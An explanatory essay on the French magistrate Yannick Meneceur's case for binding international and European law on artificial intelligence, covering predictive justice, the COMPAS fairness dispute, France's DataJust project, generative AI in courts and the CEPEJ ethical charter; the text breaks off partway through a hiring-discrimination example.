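# Yannick Meneceur's case for binding international and European law on artificial intelligence

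## Who Yannick Meneceur is and what he argued in 2020

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate who specialises in courts' use of digital technology. He argues that binding international and European law should govern artificial intelligence (AI) wherever it affects people's rights, because voluntary ethical commitments do not protect those rights well enough. He made this case in his 2020 book, *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), while working on digital policy at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg that later adopted a treaty on AI.

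### Career

In France the word *magistrat* covers both judges and prosecutors. Meneceur also has a computing qualification. According to a biography from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation, the bar for lawyers who plead before France's highest courts, he trained as an analyst at the IRA in Lille, one of the regional institutes that prepare French civil servants. He then held posts in criminal justice, where his cases included cybercrime and counterfeiting, and ran a large national IT project at the justice ministry. His biographies give no dates for these early posts.

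The dates are firmer from 2018. In September of that year, Meneceur (2018) signed *Le numérique, levier essentiel d'une meilleure efficacité et qualité de la justice* as a magistrate on secondment to the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), the Council of Europe body that studies and advises on how courts work. A month later he described himself as a policy adviser at the Council of Europe. A 2020 speaker's profile from SEEDIG, a regional forum on internet governance, titled *Yannick Meneceur*, lists him as an adviser on digital transformation. By September 2021 he was head of the Digital Development Unit. A later profile, ActuIA's *Yannick Meneceur*, lists him as a head of division, by then on leave from the judiciary instead of on secondment.

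He has since returned to the French justice system. His CV at the Université de Strasbourg, which runs to November 2024, lists him as a justice inspector, a member of the service that examines how courts and the ministry's departments work. He also teaches part-time at Strasbourg as an associate lecturer and is writing a doctoral thesis at Paris-Saclay, under Alexandra Bensamoun, on the international and European regulation of AI. The bar's biography, from autumn 2025 or later, still lists all three roles. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (Meneceur, 2025), from December 2025, adds the title of associate expert at the Institut Robert Badinter, a research institute on law and justice.

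When he wrote the book, Meneceur had first-hand knowledge of court software and worked for the Council of Europe, which drafts treaties. His views should therefore be kept separate from his employer's, though his job is no reason to dismiss his case for treaties. *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l'épreuve du développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (October 2018) includes his note that the study was a personal analysis and did not commit the Council of Europe. He included a similar note about the justice ministry in the 2025 study.

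### Treaties, regulations and soft law

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU members and other countries such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Switzerland. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and claims a "unique mandate" to create legal standards on human rights. It drafts treaties, which each state decides whether to sign and ratify, but it cannot pass laws for its members.

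The EU has a stronger instrument, the regulation. Once the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt one, it applies directly in all 27 countries, without a vote in any national parliament. It places duties on companies and public bodies, and national courts apply it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation. Meneceur noted in 2025 that it classes some uses of AI in the administration of justice as high-risk, so strict compliance duties will gradually fall on both the public sector and private firms.

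A government that ratifies a treaty is bound to the other parties to do what it promised, but it often has to change its own law before individuals can rely much on that promise in court. The advantage of a treaty is that countries outside Europe can join if the text is open to them. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the convention as global and legally binding.

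Charters, guidelines and recommendations are soft law, which may shape how people behave but which no court can enforce as such. In 2018 Meneceur still thought them useful. He acknowledged the objection that only conventions, constitutions and statutes could guarantee results, and he expected such texts to follow. Until then, he thought soft law could serve as a laboratory for separating the essential from the incidental, and could inform public debate before anyone legislated in haste. By 2020 his emphasis had shifted, and the book's subtitle is a plea for regulation.

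### Expert systems and machine learning

The argument also depends on what kind of technology the law would have to govern. Expert systems, the earlier kind, run on rules that people write by hand. To build one for divorce cases, a programmer would ask lawyers how they reason and turn their answers into rules such as "if the marriage lasted this long and the gap in wealth is this large, propose a payment". As these systems grew, they became very hard to develop and maintain. According to the Council of Europe's *History of Artificial Intelligence*, the term "artificial intelligence" was close to taboo by the 1990s, and academics preferred modest labels such as "advanced computing". Funding did not return even after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

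In machine learning, a computer looks for correlations in a large number of examples instead of following rules written by people. In Meneceur's first example, the computer uses past air temperatures and ice cream sales in a town to find the link between them, and then estimates how many ice creams a vendor will sell at 25 degrees. He then applies the same method to the *prestation compensatoire*, the sum that one spouse may have to pay the other after a French divorce. The inputs are the length of the marriage, the spouses' jobs, the gap in their wealth, and their age and health. The output is the amount the court awarded. After training on many judgments, the model can estimate how likely an award is in a new case and how the possible amounts are spread.

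The method is inductive, meaning that it generalises from cases already seen. Meneceur recalls the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that someone who has seen only white swans will wrongly conclude that all swans are white. People still have to choose the data, check it for bias and decide which correlations are causes. High ice-cream sales may come from the heat, or from one very good ice-cream maker. Identifying causes is much harder with court judgments, because the correlations are between words. Much of his criticism of "predictive justice", the commercial name for tools that estimate the outcome of a case from past decisions, stems from this difficulty.

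A lawyer who objects to an expert system can, at least in principle, find the rule at fault and challenge it. A trained model has no such rule, so any law meant to control it has to cover the data, the design and the testing.

Meneceur played down the novelty of AI. He attributed the boom since 2010 to better-performing algorithms and a change of approach, not to any discovery in basic research, and traced the foundations to Bayes's theorem of 1763 and the first mathematical model of a neuron, from 1943. This understates the research of the 2010s, which produced new designs for neural networks as well as faster ones. His basic distinction between learning from data and following hand-written rules has held up better, since it also applies to generative AI, the models that learn from data to produce text, images or code on request. In the 2025 study he still puts the French abbreviation "IA"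 in quotation marks, so that nobody mistakes a set of tools for an autonomous person.

### The 2020 book

The Belgian legal publisher Bruylant published *L'intelligence artificielle en procès: Plaidoyer pour une réglementation internationale et européenne* on 8 May 2020, in its series Macro droit – Micro droit. Both *procès* (trial) and *plaidoyer* (counsel's speech) are courtroom terms. The book-trade entry lists Antoine Garapon, Meneceur and Jan Kleijssen without specifying their roles. Garapon is a French magistrate and co-author of *Justice digitale* (2018), and Kleijssen was a senior official at the Council of Europe. Meneceur's CV includes the book among his own works, and the Council of Europe credits it to him alone.

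The book is 450 pages long but written in accessible language, according to the trade description. The description starts with the technical foundations of AI, then moves to the political problems and possible legal responses. Its premise is that AI is presented everywhere as a universal solution and urgently needs to be dissected from a European and international point of view. The book criticizes technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems mainly on its own. Meneceur had already attacked "solutionism" in the 2018 study, citing the writer Evgeny Morozov.

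On 4 June 2020, less than a month after publication, he discussed the subject at the Librairie Kléber, a Strasbourg bookshop. The other guest was Clementina Barbaro, co-secretary of CAHAI, the Council of Europe committee then examining whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The programme given in ActuIA's *What regulation for artificial intelligence?* began with the "determinism of the number" and a possible "State of the algorithms". It then covered the lessons of AI in justice, policing, health and education, and ended with how to regulate such uses while respecting the rule of law, democracy and human rights.

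The phrase "State of the algorithms" plays on *État de droit*, the French term for the rule of law. Meneceur had already raised the worry behind it in the 2018 study, where he warned that a society which reduces legal interpretation to numbers moves away from democratic representation and towards equations designed by computer scientists. He also warned that digital technology could slowly lead people into a world they had never democratically chosen. He wanted statute and the courts, not private companies, to decide what counts as a fair error rate when a system is designed.

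This is mainly a claim about who should decide, so studies of accuracy alone cannot refute it. Even if a tool predicted judgments perfectly, there would still be a question about who had authorised its use and on what terms. His other claim, that voluntary ethics falls short, is about how institutions and companies behave, so the record of the charters is evidence for or against it.

The book won the Cercle Montesquieu prize, which Meneceur received on 8 September 2021 from the French association of legal directors, who run companies' legal departments. The award has existed since 1997 and goes to the best publications on business law or the management of legal functions. The previous year's winner was Dominique Legeais's book on blockchain and digital assets. The prize is good evidence that practising lawyers found Meneceur's book useful, but weaker evidence that human rights lawyers or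 computer scientists accepted its argument. In *Yannick Meneceur receives the Cercle Montesquieu 2021 Award* (2021), his employer, the Council of Europe, praised his "tireless commitment" to a legal framework for AI and also took the prize as an endorsement of its own work on digital regulation, which was a generous reading of an award for a single author's book.

Apart from the prize, there is little evidence of how the book was received. Academic lawyers did respond to his shorter work from the same year. In *L'intelligence artificielle au risque du mythe*, Rouvière (2020), a law professor at Aix-Marseille, reviewed Meneceur's September article on DataJust, a French government project for the automated processing of personal data. He reviewed it alongside pieces by two other authors and thought them hard to ignore because they reflected a ferment of opinions and questions.

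### Other writings

Meneceur had been publishing on AI and the courts for more than two years before the book, and he has continued to write about its subject since. These are his main works, with English versions of the French titles.

| Date | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | "What future for predictive justice?" | Article |
| 2018 | "Towards an indispensable European ethical charter for artificial intelligence" | Book chapter |
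| July 2019 | "Artificial intelligence and judicial memory: The great misunderstanding" | Article, as main author |
| May 2020 | *Artificial intelligence on trial* | Book |
| September 2020 | "DataJust facing the challenges of artificial intelligence" | Article |
| May 2021 | "Justice and artificial intelligence: trust will come from international regulation" | Article |
| July 2021 | "The legal frameworks of intergovernmental organisations for regulating artificial intelligence" | Article |
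| 2022 | "Four shades of AI regulation" | Article, as contributing author |
| 2023 | "Artificial Intelligence, Public Administration, and the Rule of Law" | Book chapter |
| November 2024 | *Generative artificial intelligence and legal professionals* | Book |
| 2025 | "Justice and artificial intelligence: Ambitions of an approximation industry" | Article |
| December 2025 | *The digital transformation of justice* | Study, as director |

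Meneceur's two 2021 articles continue the plea most directly. The May article has the thesis as its title, and in the July article he turned to the organisations that would have to write the rules. "Four shades of AI regulation" maps the conflicts over norms and definitions. He wrote it with co-authors including Bilel Benbouzid and Nathalie Smuha, according to *Yannick Meneceur*, his page on the French journals portal Cairn.info. He also wrote the chapter on the Council of Europe's perspective in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a collective volume on AI law. Because the chapter covers the Council's perspective, it is weaker evidence of his personal views than the articles are.

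In his 2024 book he turned to lawyers' own use of generative AI. He teaches the same subject at Strasbourg, from the technical basics to the legal and ethical framework, and also gives a course on the international and European regulation of AI. He created "Les Temps Électriques", a podcast on law and digital technology, for a wider audience.

The 2025 study came out of four years of work with master's students at Strasbourg, who gathered testimony from people in the field. Meneceur is calmer in it than he was in 2018. He says enthusiasm for statistical prediction of court decisions has died down after serious disappointments, and he concludes that the French justice system has not given in to technosolutionism in its digital transformation. His complaints are now at least as much about obsolete software, applications that cannot exchange data and a chronic shortage of resources.

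## What studies of court tools show

### Predicting from past judgments

Meneceur's case against predictive justice starts from what a written judgment leaves out. In October 2018 he accepted that an analyst could use his divorce model not only to estimate awards but also to test, for instance, whether adultery or a far too high claim was associated with larger or smaller sums. He doubted that such correlations could explain why the judge reached the decision.

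Suppose that awards are higher in judgments that mention adultery. Judges may have held the adultery against the richer spouse. But couples who fight about adultery in court may also have been married longer or have more money to divide, and those differences could explain the higher awards. Readers cannot tell from the text which explanation is right, because it contains only the reasons that the judge chose to write down.

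Rouvière (2021), who helped design a legal search engine called Juri'predis, reached a similar view in *Dix problèmes épistémologiques sur la justice prédictive*. He argued that rules of law limit how a judge can justify a decision but do not cause it. He also warned against confusing statistics with probabilities, because a run of rulings in one direction does not by itself give the chance that the next judge will rule the same way.

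Yet Rouvière also weakened Meneceur's objection by pointing out that an AI system succeeds if it reproduces equivalent results, whether or not it copies the decision-maker's psychology. An insurer setting money aside for a claim needs a good estimate and doesn't need to know the judge's motives. Some early models were fairly accurate. Meneceur's 2025 study cites a 2014 model that forecast US Supreme Court decisions with about 70% accuracy, and a 2016 model that classified 584 European Court of Human Rights cases as violations or non-violations with 79% accuracy. The 2016 model used the text of judgments the court had already written, though, which is easier than forecasting from the parties' filings.

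French courts in the Douai and Rennes areas tested such software for a year in civil cases. Some judges found that it added little, while others saw it as a way of consulting many colleagues at once.

His other argument is about how judges would use the forecasts. A range of past awards describes what courts have done, but if judges start to treat the middle of the range as the correct sum, it becomes a rule that no parliament voted for. This is what he means by solutionism in the courts: the sellers of these tools present the output as a norm to follow, when it is an imperfect picture of a reality that people should first try to understand. Meneceur wrote in September 2018 that scales of awards drawn from past rulings could not be prescriptive. He cited a 2013 ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, that such scales cannot replace the law or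 narrow the judge's room for interpretation.

The reply is that judges who cannot see what other courts do will unknowingly treat like cases differently. Xavier Henry made this argument in 2020 in support of a database of rulings on unfair contract terms. As Rouvière summarised it, judges could take account of other appeal courts' positions, and everyone might become equal before the case law. Meneceur's own distinction allows for this. He suggested using the same model descriptively, to check whether predicted divorce awards differ by place of residence for couples in the same position.

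In September 2018 Meneceur praised case-management software, which follows a file from registration through to the statistics, and cited Estonia and Norway as successes. He also liked audio and video recording of hearings. In Poland the recorded reading of a ruling is the official version by default. The countries that spent most on court IT had not consistently become better at getting through cases, and Belgium's expensive Phénix project never came into service. Clear policies and project teams close to the users seemed to matter more than spending.

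### The COMPAS dispute

Meneceur turned to the United States for evidence of harm. Some courts there use COMPAS, a commercial program, when deciding whether to detain people before trial or how to sentence them. It processes answers to 137 questions about the person and their criminal record, none of them about ethnic origin. The judge receives scores for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court.

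In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores with what happened to nearly 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to Meneceur, only 61% of the predictions were right, and the tool overstated the risk for Black defendants. White defendants who reoffended were twice as likely as Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score.

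His 61% figure needs correcting. It is the share of people COMPAS rated medium or high risk whom the police arrested again within two years, so it omits people the tool correctly rated low risk. With them included, about 65% of the ratings were correct, in a table covering some 7,200 people. The tool's errors did differ by race. Among people with no new arrest, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk.

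Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the journalists had misread the data. It said that people rated high risk reoffended at the same rate whatever their ethnicity. ProPublica's own counts nearly match this claim. Of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Krishna Gummadi, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, concluded that the findings did not contradict each other. Northpointe and ProPublica had used different ideas of fairness. Northpointe looked at how often a high score proved right, while ProPublica looked at how often people who did not reoffend had received one.

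An invented example shows how both can be right. A tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and reoffending is more common in group A than in group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged by the tool | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

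The maker can truthfully say that the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group and that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. A critic can also correctly point out that non-reoffenders in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged equals the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, times the share of reoffenders flagged, times the number of wrong flags per right flag. That is 500/500 × 0.6 × 200/300, or 40%, for group A and 200/800 × 0.6 × 80/120, or 10%, for group B. Because the last two terms are the same for both groups, their different ratios of reoffenders to non-reoffenders make the gap unavoidable.

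Suppose the designers cut the wrong flags in group A to 10% while still catching 300 reoffenders. Then 300 of the 350 people flagged in group A would reoffend, or 86%, against 60% in group B, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can equalise all these measures only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

This weakens part of Meneceur's explanation. He wrote that COMPAS had combined data, including place of residence, in a way that indirectly gave too much weight to ethnicity. That may have happened, but unequal errors do not prove it, since the invented tool produces them without using any address. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, and a gap like that is enough to make the error rates differ. He also relied on Gummadi's point that a tool set to catch more reoffenders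 will wrongly flag more people. That is true, but it applies within every group and does not explain a difference between groups.

None of this shows that COMPAS is unbiased. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what people do, so if officers patrol some districts more heavily, the gap in arrests will be wider than the gap in crime. A tool can then pass Northpointe's test and still give courts scores that reflect biased policing.

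The arithmetic does support Meneceur's claim that statute and the courts should settle what counts as a fair error rate, since someone has to choose. American courts could have done so in the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant. The state's supreme court held that a judge who sees a COMPAS score keeps full discretion, and on 26 June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. Its refusal was not a ruling on the merits and left open which errors a court should tolerate.

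### DataJust

In France, a decree of 27 March 2020 allowed the justice ministry to spend two years developing DataJust, software meant to learn from court decisions how much compensation people receive for bodily injury. The ministry wanted to give injured people better information. The software would also have produced scales of compensation, a kind of output that Meneceur had said could never be prescriptive.

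His article on the project appeared that September. According to Rouvière's review, he warned that users stop checking what a machine tells them against their own experience. He argued that AI does well in closed settings such as the game of go, where the rules never change, and less well in open ones such as law. He wrote that AI's results were approximate and fell well short of the hype. He thought a moratorium on AI in the justice system was reasonable.

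France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected opponents' challenges to the DataJust decree on 30 December 2021, but the ministry abandoned the project anyway on 13 January 2022. In his 2025 study, Meneceur attributes this mainly to excessive technical complexity. The team had to establish whether 40 criteria were relevant to the compensation of injuries, and preventing bias would have taken considerable resources. The database was skewed because it held only appeal decisions, and most disputes never reach appeal. Critics had also objected to the use of personal data and to the lack of consultation with lawyers.

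Much of this fits what he had predicted, although the account is also his own. But the missing first-instance rulings were a gap in the data that France has been filling, and by 2023–2024, 48 first-instance courts were publishing their civil decisions online. DataJust failed with the data and methods of 2020 to 2022, which is poor evidence that nobody could build such a tool. Because it never got past the experimental stage, it also provides no evidence about what would happen if judges used one. Rouvière made a similar complaint in 2020, that the fiercest criticism of legal AI was aimed at projects rather than at anything that existed.

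### Generative AI

In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted in LexisNexis' promotional paper *Anticipez les mutations du droit avec l'IA générative*, Meneceur proposes that lawyers use AI sparingly and in proportion to the need, because of the risk of bias, the energy consumed and the danger of technosolutionism. A firm should first ask why it wants such a tool, then look for the tasks where it would add most value.

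His 2025 study contains two good answers to that question, and neither depends on a language model. A judge who handles consumer credit disputes wrote an application that fills in standard documents and checks whether a loan's true annual rate exceeds the legal limit. More than a hundred colleagues came to use it regularly. A ministry service that texts people reminders of their appointments cut missed appearances by 30%.

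Meneceur called AI in justice an "approximation industry" in the title of a 2025 article. In the study from the end of that year, he argues that a language model trained on millions of rulings learns only from the final decisions, not from the hearing, the exchanges between the parties or the way the case file developed. Lawyers rank their sources by authority, but he says the model's statistics reduce these differences. The model may give too much weight to first-instance decisions, because there are so many of them, and too little to the rare rulings that settle a point of law.

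This is a fair criticism of a model that answers only from its training data. It is weaker when the tool is given the pleadings in the case, or searches a database in which rulings are sorted by court. Cour de cassation (2025), a report by a working group of judges, registry staff and data scientists, proposes both uses. Such a tool can still misread these documents, but a judge can open them and check.

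The French Sénat made a related argument in a December 2024 report. The Sénat accepted that generative models can do legal research, summarise documents and draft standard texts, but argued that nobody can guarantee their reliability because they work by probability and cannot judge the relevance of their own answers. The premise is sound, but the conclusion is hasty, because a method based on probability can be very reliable or very unreliable, and its reliability can only be established by measuring it.

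In a Stanford study, described in a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, early language models invented legal information between 69% and 88% of the time. The models available in 2026 are far more capable, so those percentages are out of date. Invented citations have nevertheless reached the courts. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. Better models invent citations less often per question, but far more people are now asking questions, and a lawyer who has seen a tool be right fifty times is less likely to check its next answer. Meneceur pointed out the same weakness in the users of DataJust.

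The fullest survey of the tools courts use is CEPEJ's *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026). It lists 176 digital tools, mostly European and not all of them AI, including 51 added in 2025. Only two of the new tools forecast the outcome of disputes, which supports Meneceur's view that enthusiasm for prediction has faded. But 33 of the new tools support decisions, a category that includes summarising files, extracting facts from claims and calculating scales for sentences and compensation. The aim of DataJust is therefore still being pursued after the project ended, under the less provocative label of decision support. CEPEJ has had no report of a fully automated decision without human supervision.

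The Cour de cassation has been more cautious. According to Meneceur's study, the court found no decision aid acceptable. The working group's summary is milder. The group found no need for such a tool, partly because the court's judges are so specialised, and said that decision aids would raise major ethical and legal questions in a court of last resort. It was more open to them in the lower courts, where it thought those questions were probably less acute.

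Speed is the simplest argument for the rest. The court has used machine learning to anonymise rulings since 2019, and in 2020 it introduced a tool that helps send appeals to the right chamber, which it says has considerably improved the work of the department concerned. The working group described an unprecedented resource crisis and low-value tasks that take people hours and a machine seconds. It also argued that software can help with consistency by finding rulings that contradict each other, or the same new question arising in many courts at once, among more decisions than any team could reasonably read. This seems the best use, because it shows judges where they disagree and leaves them to settle it.

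According to CEPEJ, no evidence yet shows that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more just, and countries have no systematic way of collecting data on its effects. CEPEJ also found that courts often want the technology for its own sake, without a clearly defined problem to solve. Meneceur has made that complaint since 2018. CEPEJ bases it on a survey of tools in service, though he once worked for CEPEJ.

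Amica, an online service backed by the Australian government, suggests how separating couples might divide their property, based on the length of the relationship, what each partner contributed and what each will need. This closely resembles Meneceur's divorce example, except that the suggestion goes to the couple, who are free to refuse it. For couples who would otherwise pay lawyers or give up, the service could be a real gain in access to justice. But they may also mistake the suggestion for the law, with no judge or lawyer there to correct them.

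Meneceur also worries about unequal access to good tools. Large firms can afford specialised systems trained on their own files, while small practices use general ones that are more prone to error, and this difference could affect their clients' chances in court. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, called for lawyers to be trained, and concluded that researchers and public authorities would be crucial to ensuring that such technology improves access to justice.

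## Why he moved from ethics charters to binding law

### How his position changed

In October 2018 Meneceur already doubted that technology companies should write their own rules. Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were promoting "ethics by design" or "human rights by design", and he asked whose ethics they meant. He wrote that any claim to self-regulation immediately raises questions of legitimacy, relevance and effectiveness. The Council of Europe had exchanged letters with eight technology firms in November 2017, but he thought that talks between companies and public institutions had not yet produced a concrete, shared framework.

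At that point he wanted a common European ethical framework. His CV at the Université de Strasbourg lists a 2018 chapter whose title calls a European charter on AI "indispensable" and a March 2019 article on the lessons of Europe's AI ethics. He defended such texts as a laboratory for later legislation, which he expected to come. In a footnote he mentioned the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, as a model already under discussion.

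By early 2020 his tone was firmer. Shortly before the book came out, he told Avenue Code, a software consultancy, that fair access to a judge was not "a simple ethic" for operators to respect but "a binding and imperative legal framework". He was describing the European Convention on Human Rights, so he was restating existing law and not yet demanding new law. He made that demand in the book's subtitle that May, and again a year later in the title of an article, where he wrote that trust will come from international regulation.

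Meneceur's position changed less than the titles suggest. In 2018 he expected binding law to be the next step, and by 2021 he was calling for it. He had always distrusted self-regulation and wanted statute and the courts to settle questions that designers were settling by default. CAHAI had also begun examining a possible treaty in 2019, and it is hard to tell whether that work persuaded him or gave him an opening to argue for something he already believed.

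### His six principles and the CEPEJ charter

The October 2018 article ends with six principles for machine learning applied to court decisions. Meneceur drew on declarations from Toronto and Montreal, the French data protection authority and Google's principles, and he called his list exploratory. In December CEPEJ adopted its European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems, which has five principles. CEPEJ (2018) called the charter the first European instrument of its kind and addressed it to legal technology start-ups as well as public bodies.

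The two lists overlap heavily. The last column of the table translates them into steps for a court that is buying a tool.

| Meneceur, October 2018 | Closest charter principle, December 2018 | What the court would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Non-discrimination | Check whether the tool repeats bias in past rulings, and whether the supplier has corrected or disclosed it |
| Guarantee a fair trial and an effective remedy | Fundamental rights; user control | Leave judges free to depart from the tool's suggestion and keep access to a judge open |
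| Prevent profiling; protect dignity and private life | Fundamental rights | Refuse uses that profile judges, lawyers, parties or witnesses in ways that invade their privacy or put pressure on them |
| Assess effects on rights from the design stage | Fundamental rights | Ask for evidence that lawyers and social scientists reviewed the design |
| Guarantee data quality and security | Quality and security | Get proof that the rulings came from certified sources and that nobody altered them |
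| Transparency, neutrality and fairness | Transparency, impartiality and fairness | Obtain a plain explanation of the tool and allow outside audits |

The wording on data is nearly identical. The clearest difference is that the charter makes user control a separate principle. Under this principle, honorary magistrate Christian Byk explained in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of the French association for artificial intelligence (AfIA), judges must be able to go back to the rulings and data behind a result and reach a different decision. He added that the parties should learn in clear language whether the tool's proposed solution binds them.

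Meneceur had treated the judge's freedom as part of the right to a fair trial, and he added that no judge or lawyer should be liable merely for departing from a system's suggestion. Most judges will follow the software if they can get into trouble only for ignoring it.

He also wanted suppliers to measure and publish error rates, open their training data, and explain the system's logic clearly enough for a party to contest it in court. A court buying software that estimates compensation would therefore need test results and an explanation it could give to the injured person's lawyer. He suggested that national or European bodies, perhaps "commissioners for algorithms", could do the auditing.

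The charter gives buyers a ranking of uses, which his article does not. According to Byk, it encourages case-law search and better access to law without reservation. It requires strong methodological precautions for scales of awards and online dispute resolution, and these would have applied to DataJust. It calls for more research on profiling judges and forecasting their decisions. It advises the most extreme caution for profiling individuals in criminal cases, as COMPAS does, and for confining a judge to the mass of past rulings. Byk nevertheless judged the charter more indicative than prescriptive.

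Meneceur's part in the charter is unclear. He was on secondment to CEPEJ in September 2018, and the parallels in wording suggest he knew the draft or the drafters knew his work. However, ActuIA's biography mentions his comparative work on European court systems and his expertise in regulating AI, but not the charter, and the Strasbourg list of his publications does not include it.

There is more evidence that people know the charter than that courts apply it. Oberto (2024), who chairs a CEPEJ working group, described it in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities* as a reference in the field that had been presented worldwide. Wide recognition would not show that any court had rejected an AI tool because of the charter. CEPEJ took five years to turn the principles into a practical assessment tool, which it adopted in December 2023. The assessment covers 14 risks, including the profiling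 of judges, pressure to use AI, and legal provisions invented by generative models.

CEPEJ planned to update the assessment tool after piloting it. In October 2024 Oberto still described the pilot as upcoming, although CEPEJ had by then identified 92 AI systems in the judicial field across the member states. Courts were acquiring software faster than anyone was checking it against the charter. This supports Meneceur's later position, but the follow-up may have been slow because CEPEJ was short of staff or money, and a treaty without inspectors could have the same problem.

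### The argument for binding law

Meneceur begins his case for binding law by arguing that voluntary principles have neither a democratic mandate nor any means of enforcement. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, similarly told Le Monde before the 2023 AI summit in Britain that voluntary commitments were insufficient, "as we saw with social networks" (Piquard, 2023). Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer who introduced the AfIA bulletin, was less dismissive. She wrote that legal rules come with tools of coercion and moral norms seldom do, but that ethical norms are sometimes the source of legal ones. This is close to Meneceur's idea of a laboratory.

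The usual objection to binding law is that it ages quickly. Wells (2025), in *Vers une gouvernance éthique de l'intelligence artificielle*, put the speed of technological change first among five challenges for governing AI. A statute written around the court tools of 2018 could easily have missed chatbots. Meneceur's answer in 2018 was to try rules out as soft law before parliaments acted. But practical guidance for the charter took five years to arrive, which suggests that soft law is not always quick either.

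A harder problem is that binding law can return power to companies. Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, wrote in the AfIA bulletin that the draft AI Act left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Their working groups consisted mostly of representatives of large private technology firms. If those firms write the standards used to show compliance, Meneceur's question about legitimacy applies to binding law too.

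He also argued that companies' conduct departs from the ethics they advertise. In a 2018 article he declined to discuss their motives, but wrote that what some entrepreneurs did differed in many respects from what they said. The article gives one example of secrecy, in which Northpointe contested the criticism of COMPAS without making its method transparent. In the Avenue Code interview he added that economic gain often takes precedence over human rights, and that AI had sometimes been oversold in ways that harmed individuals. This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but the claim does not have to hold for every firm. A binding rule is useful if some firms would otherwise break their promises, and it protects honest firms from being undercut.

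Large suppliers can afford impact workshops, outside audits and traceable data more easily than small ones, so strict rules could strengthen the companies Meneceur distrusts. His closest reply, in the interview, is that a technology can bring real collective benefit without being profitable. That may answer people who judge technology by its profits, but it does not help a start-up that cannot pay for an audit.

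Graduated duties would help more. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament supported regulation but objected to uniform rules, because many businesses make only fairly basic use of generative AI. Meneceur had conceded the need for specific rules in 2018. Citing an observation by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft that there is no general ethics of engineering, he concluded that principles common to all machine learning should be combined with specific rules for the courts. The concession is sensible, but it means that a single general treaty is not enough on its own.

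His most persuasive argument is that a person whose rights are harmed needs a judge. He cited e-Court, a private online arbitration service in the Netherlands that had caused controversy because it complicated access to the courts and lacked transparency. A code of ethics does little for someone in dispute with such a service, because no court will enforce it.

But existing law may already provide the remedy. In *How can artificial intelligence be regulated?* (Caulier, 2021), Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris pointed out that data protection law and the rules for sectors such as health and finance already apply to AI. Meneceur similarly told Avenue Code that the European Convention on Human Rights gives states a "very precise" framework, and he noted in his 2018 article that EU data protection law attaches specific duties to automated decisions with legal effects.

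The best argument for new law is that a right is of little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. A person turned down by a program may have a good discrimination claim and no idea how the program scored her. Duties to test, document and explain a system before anyone uses it would create the evidence she needs. The Convention also binds states directly, and companies mostly through the laws that states pass. These are good reasons for new law, but only for fairly modest duties of proof and disclosure that make existing rights usable.

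Meneceur thinks national rules are not enough. His 2018 survey of the market found products such as Lex Machina, IBM's Watson and Luminance on sale in several European countries. *L'Intelligence artificielle* (2024), from Ifri, the French institute of international relations, went further, saying that regulation would make sense only if it were global and that governments now had to get beyond general principles.

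This claim is weaker for courts, because a justice ministry does not need a treaty to control what its own courts buy. It can write its conditions into the contract wherever the supplier is based. The case for common rules is stronger for software that law firms, insurers and employers buy on an international market. Even there, countries may reach agreement only by making the rules vague. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules around the world, warns that loose use of the term "AI regulation" can leave people believing they are better protected than they are.

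### What the law should cover

By 2023 the EU and the Council of Europe were both negotiating binding texts, and their drafters had to decide what counted as AI. Meneceur had already worked on disputes over that definition for the 2022 article "Four shades of AI regulation". In *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, published in Le Point in 2023, he and five others proposed dropping the term "artificial intelligence". His co-signatories were Nevejans, two other lawyers, the mathematician Philippe Besse and the roboticist Raja Chatila.

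The signatories began with a case they called "not entirely fictional", in which two people with the same degree apply for a job. Khadija, a recent graduate, is married with a child, lives in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor area north-east of Paris, and lists oriental dance among her hobbies. Nicolas lives in the wealthy seventh arrondissement and plays volleyball. Only Nicolas gets an interview, and Khadija then learns that the recruiters used software based on "artificial intelligence".

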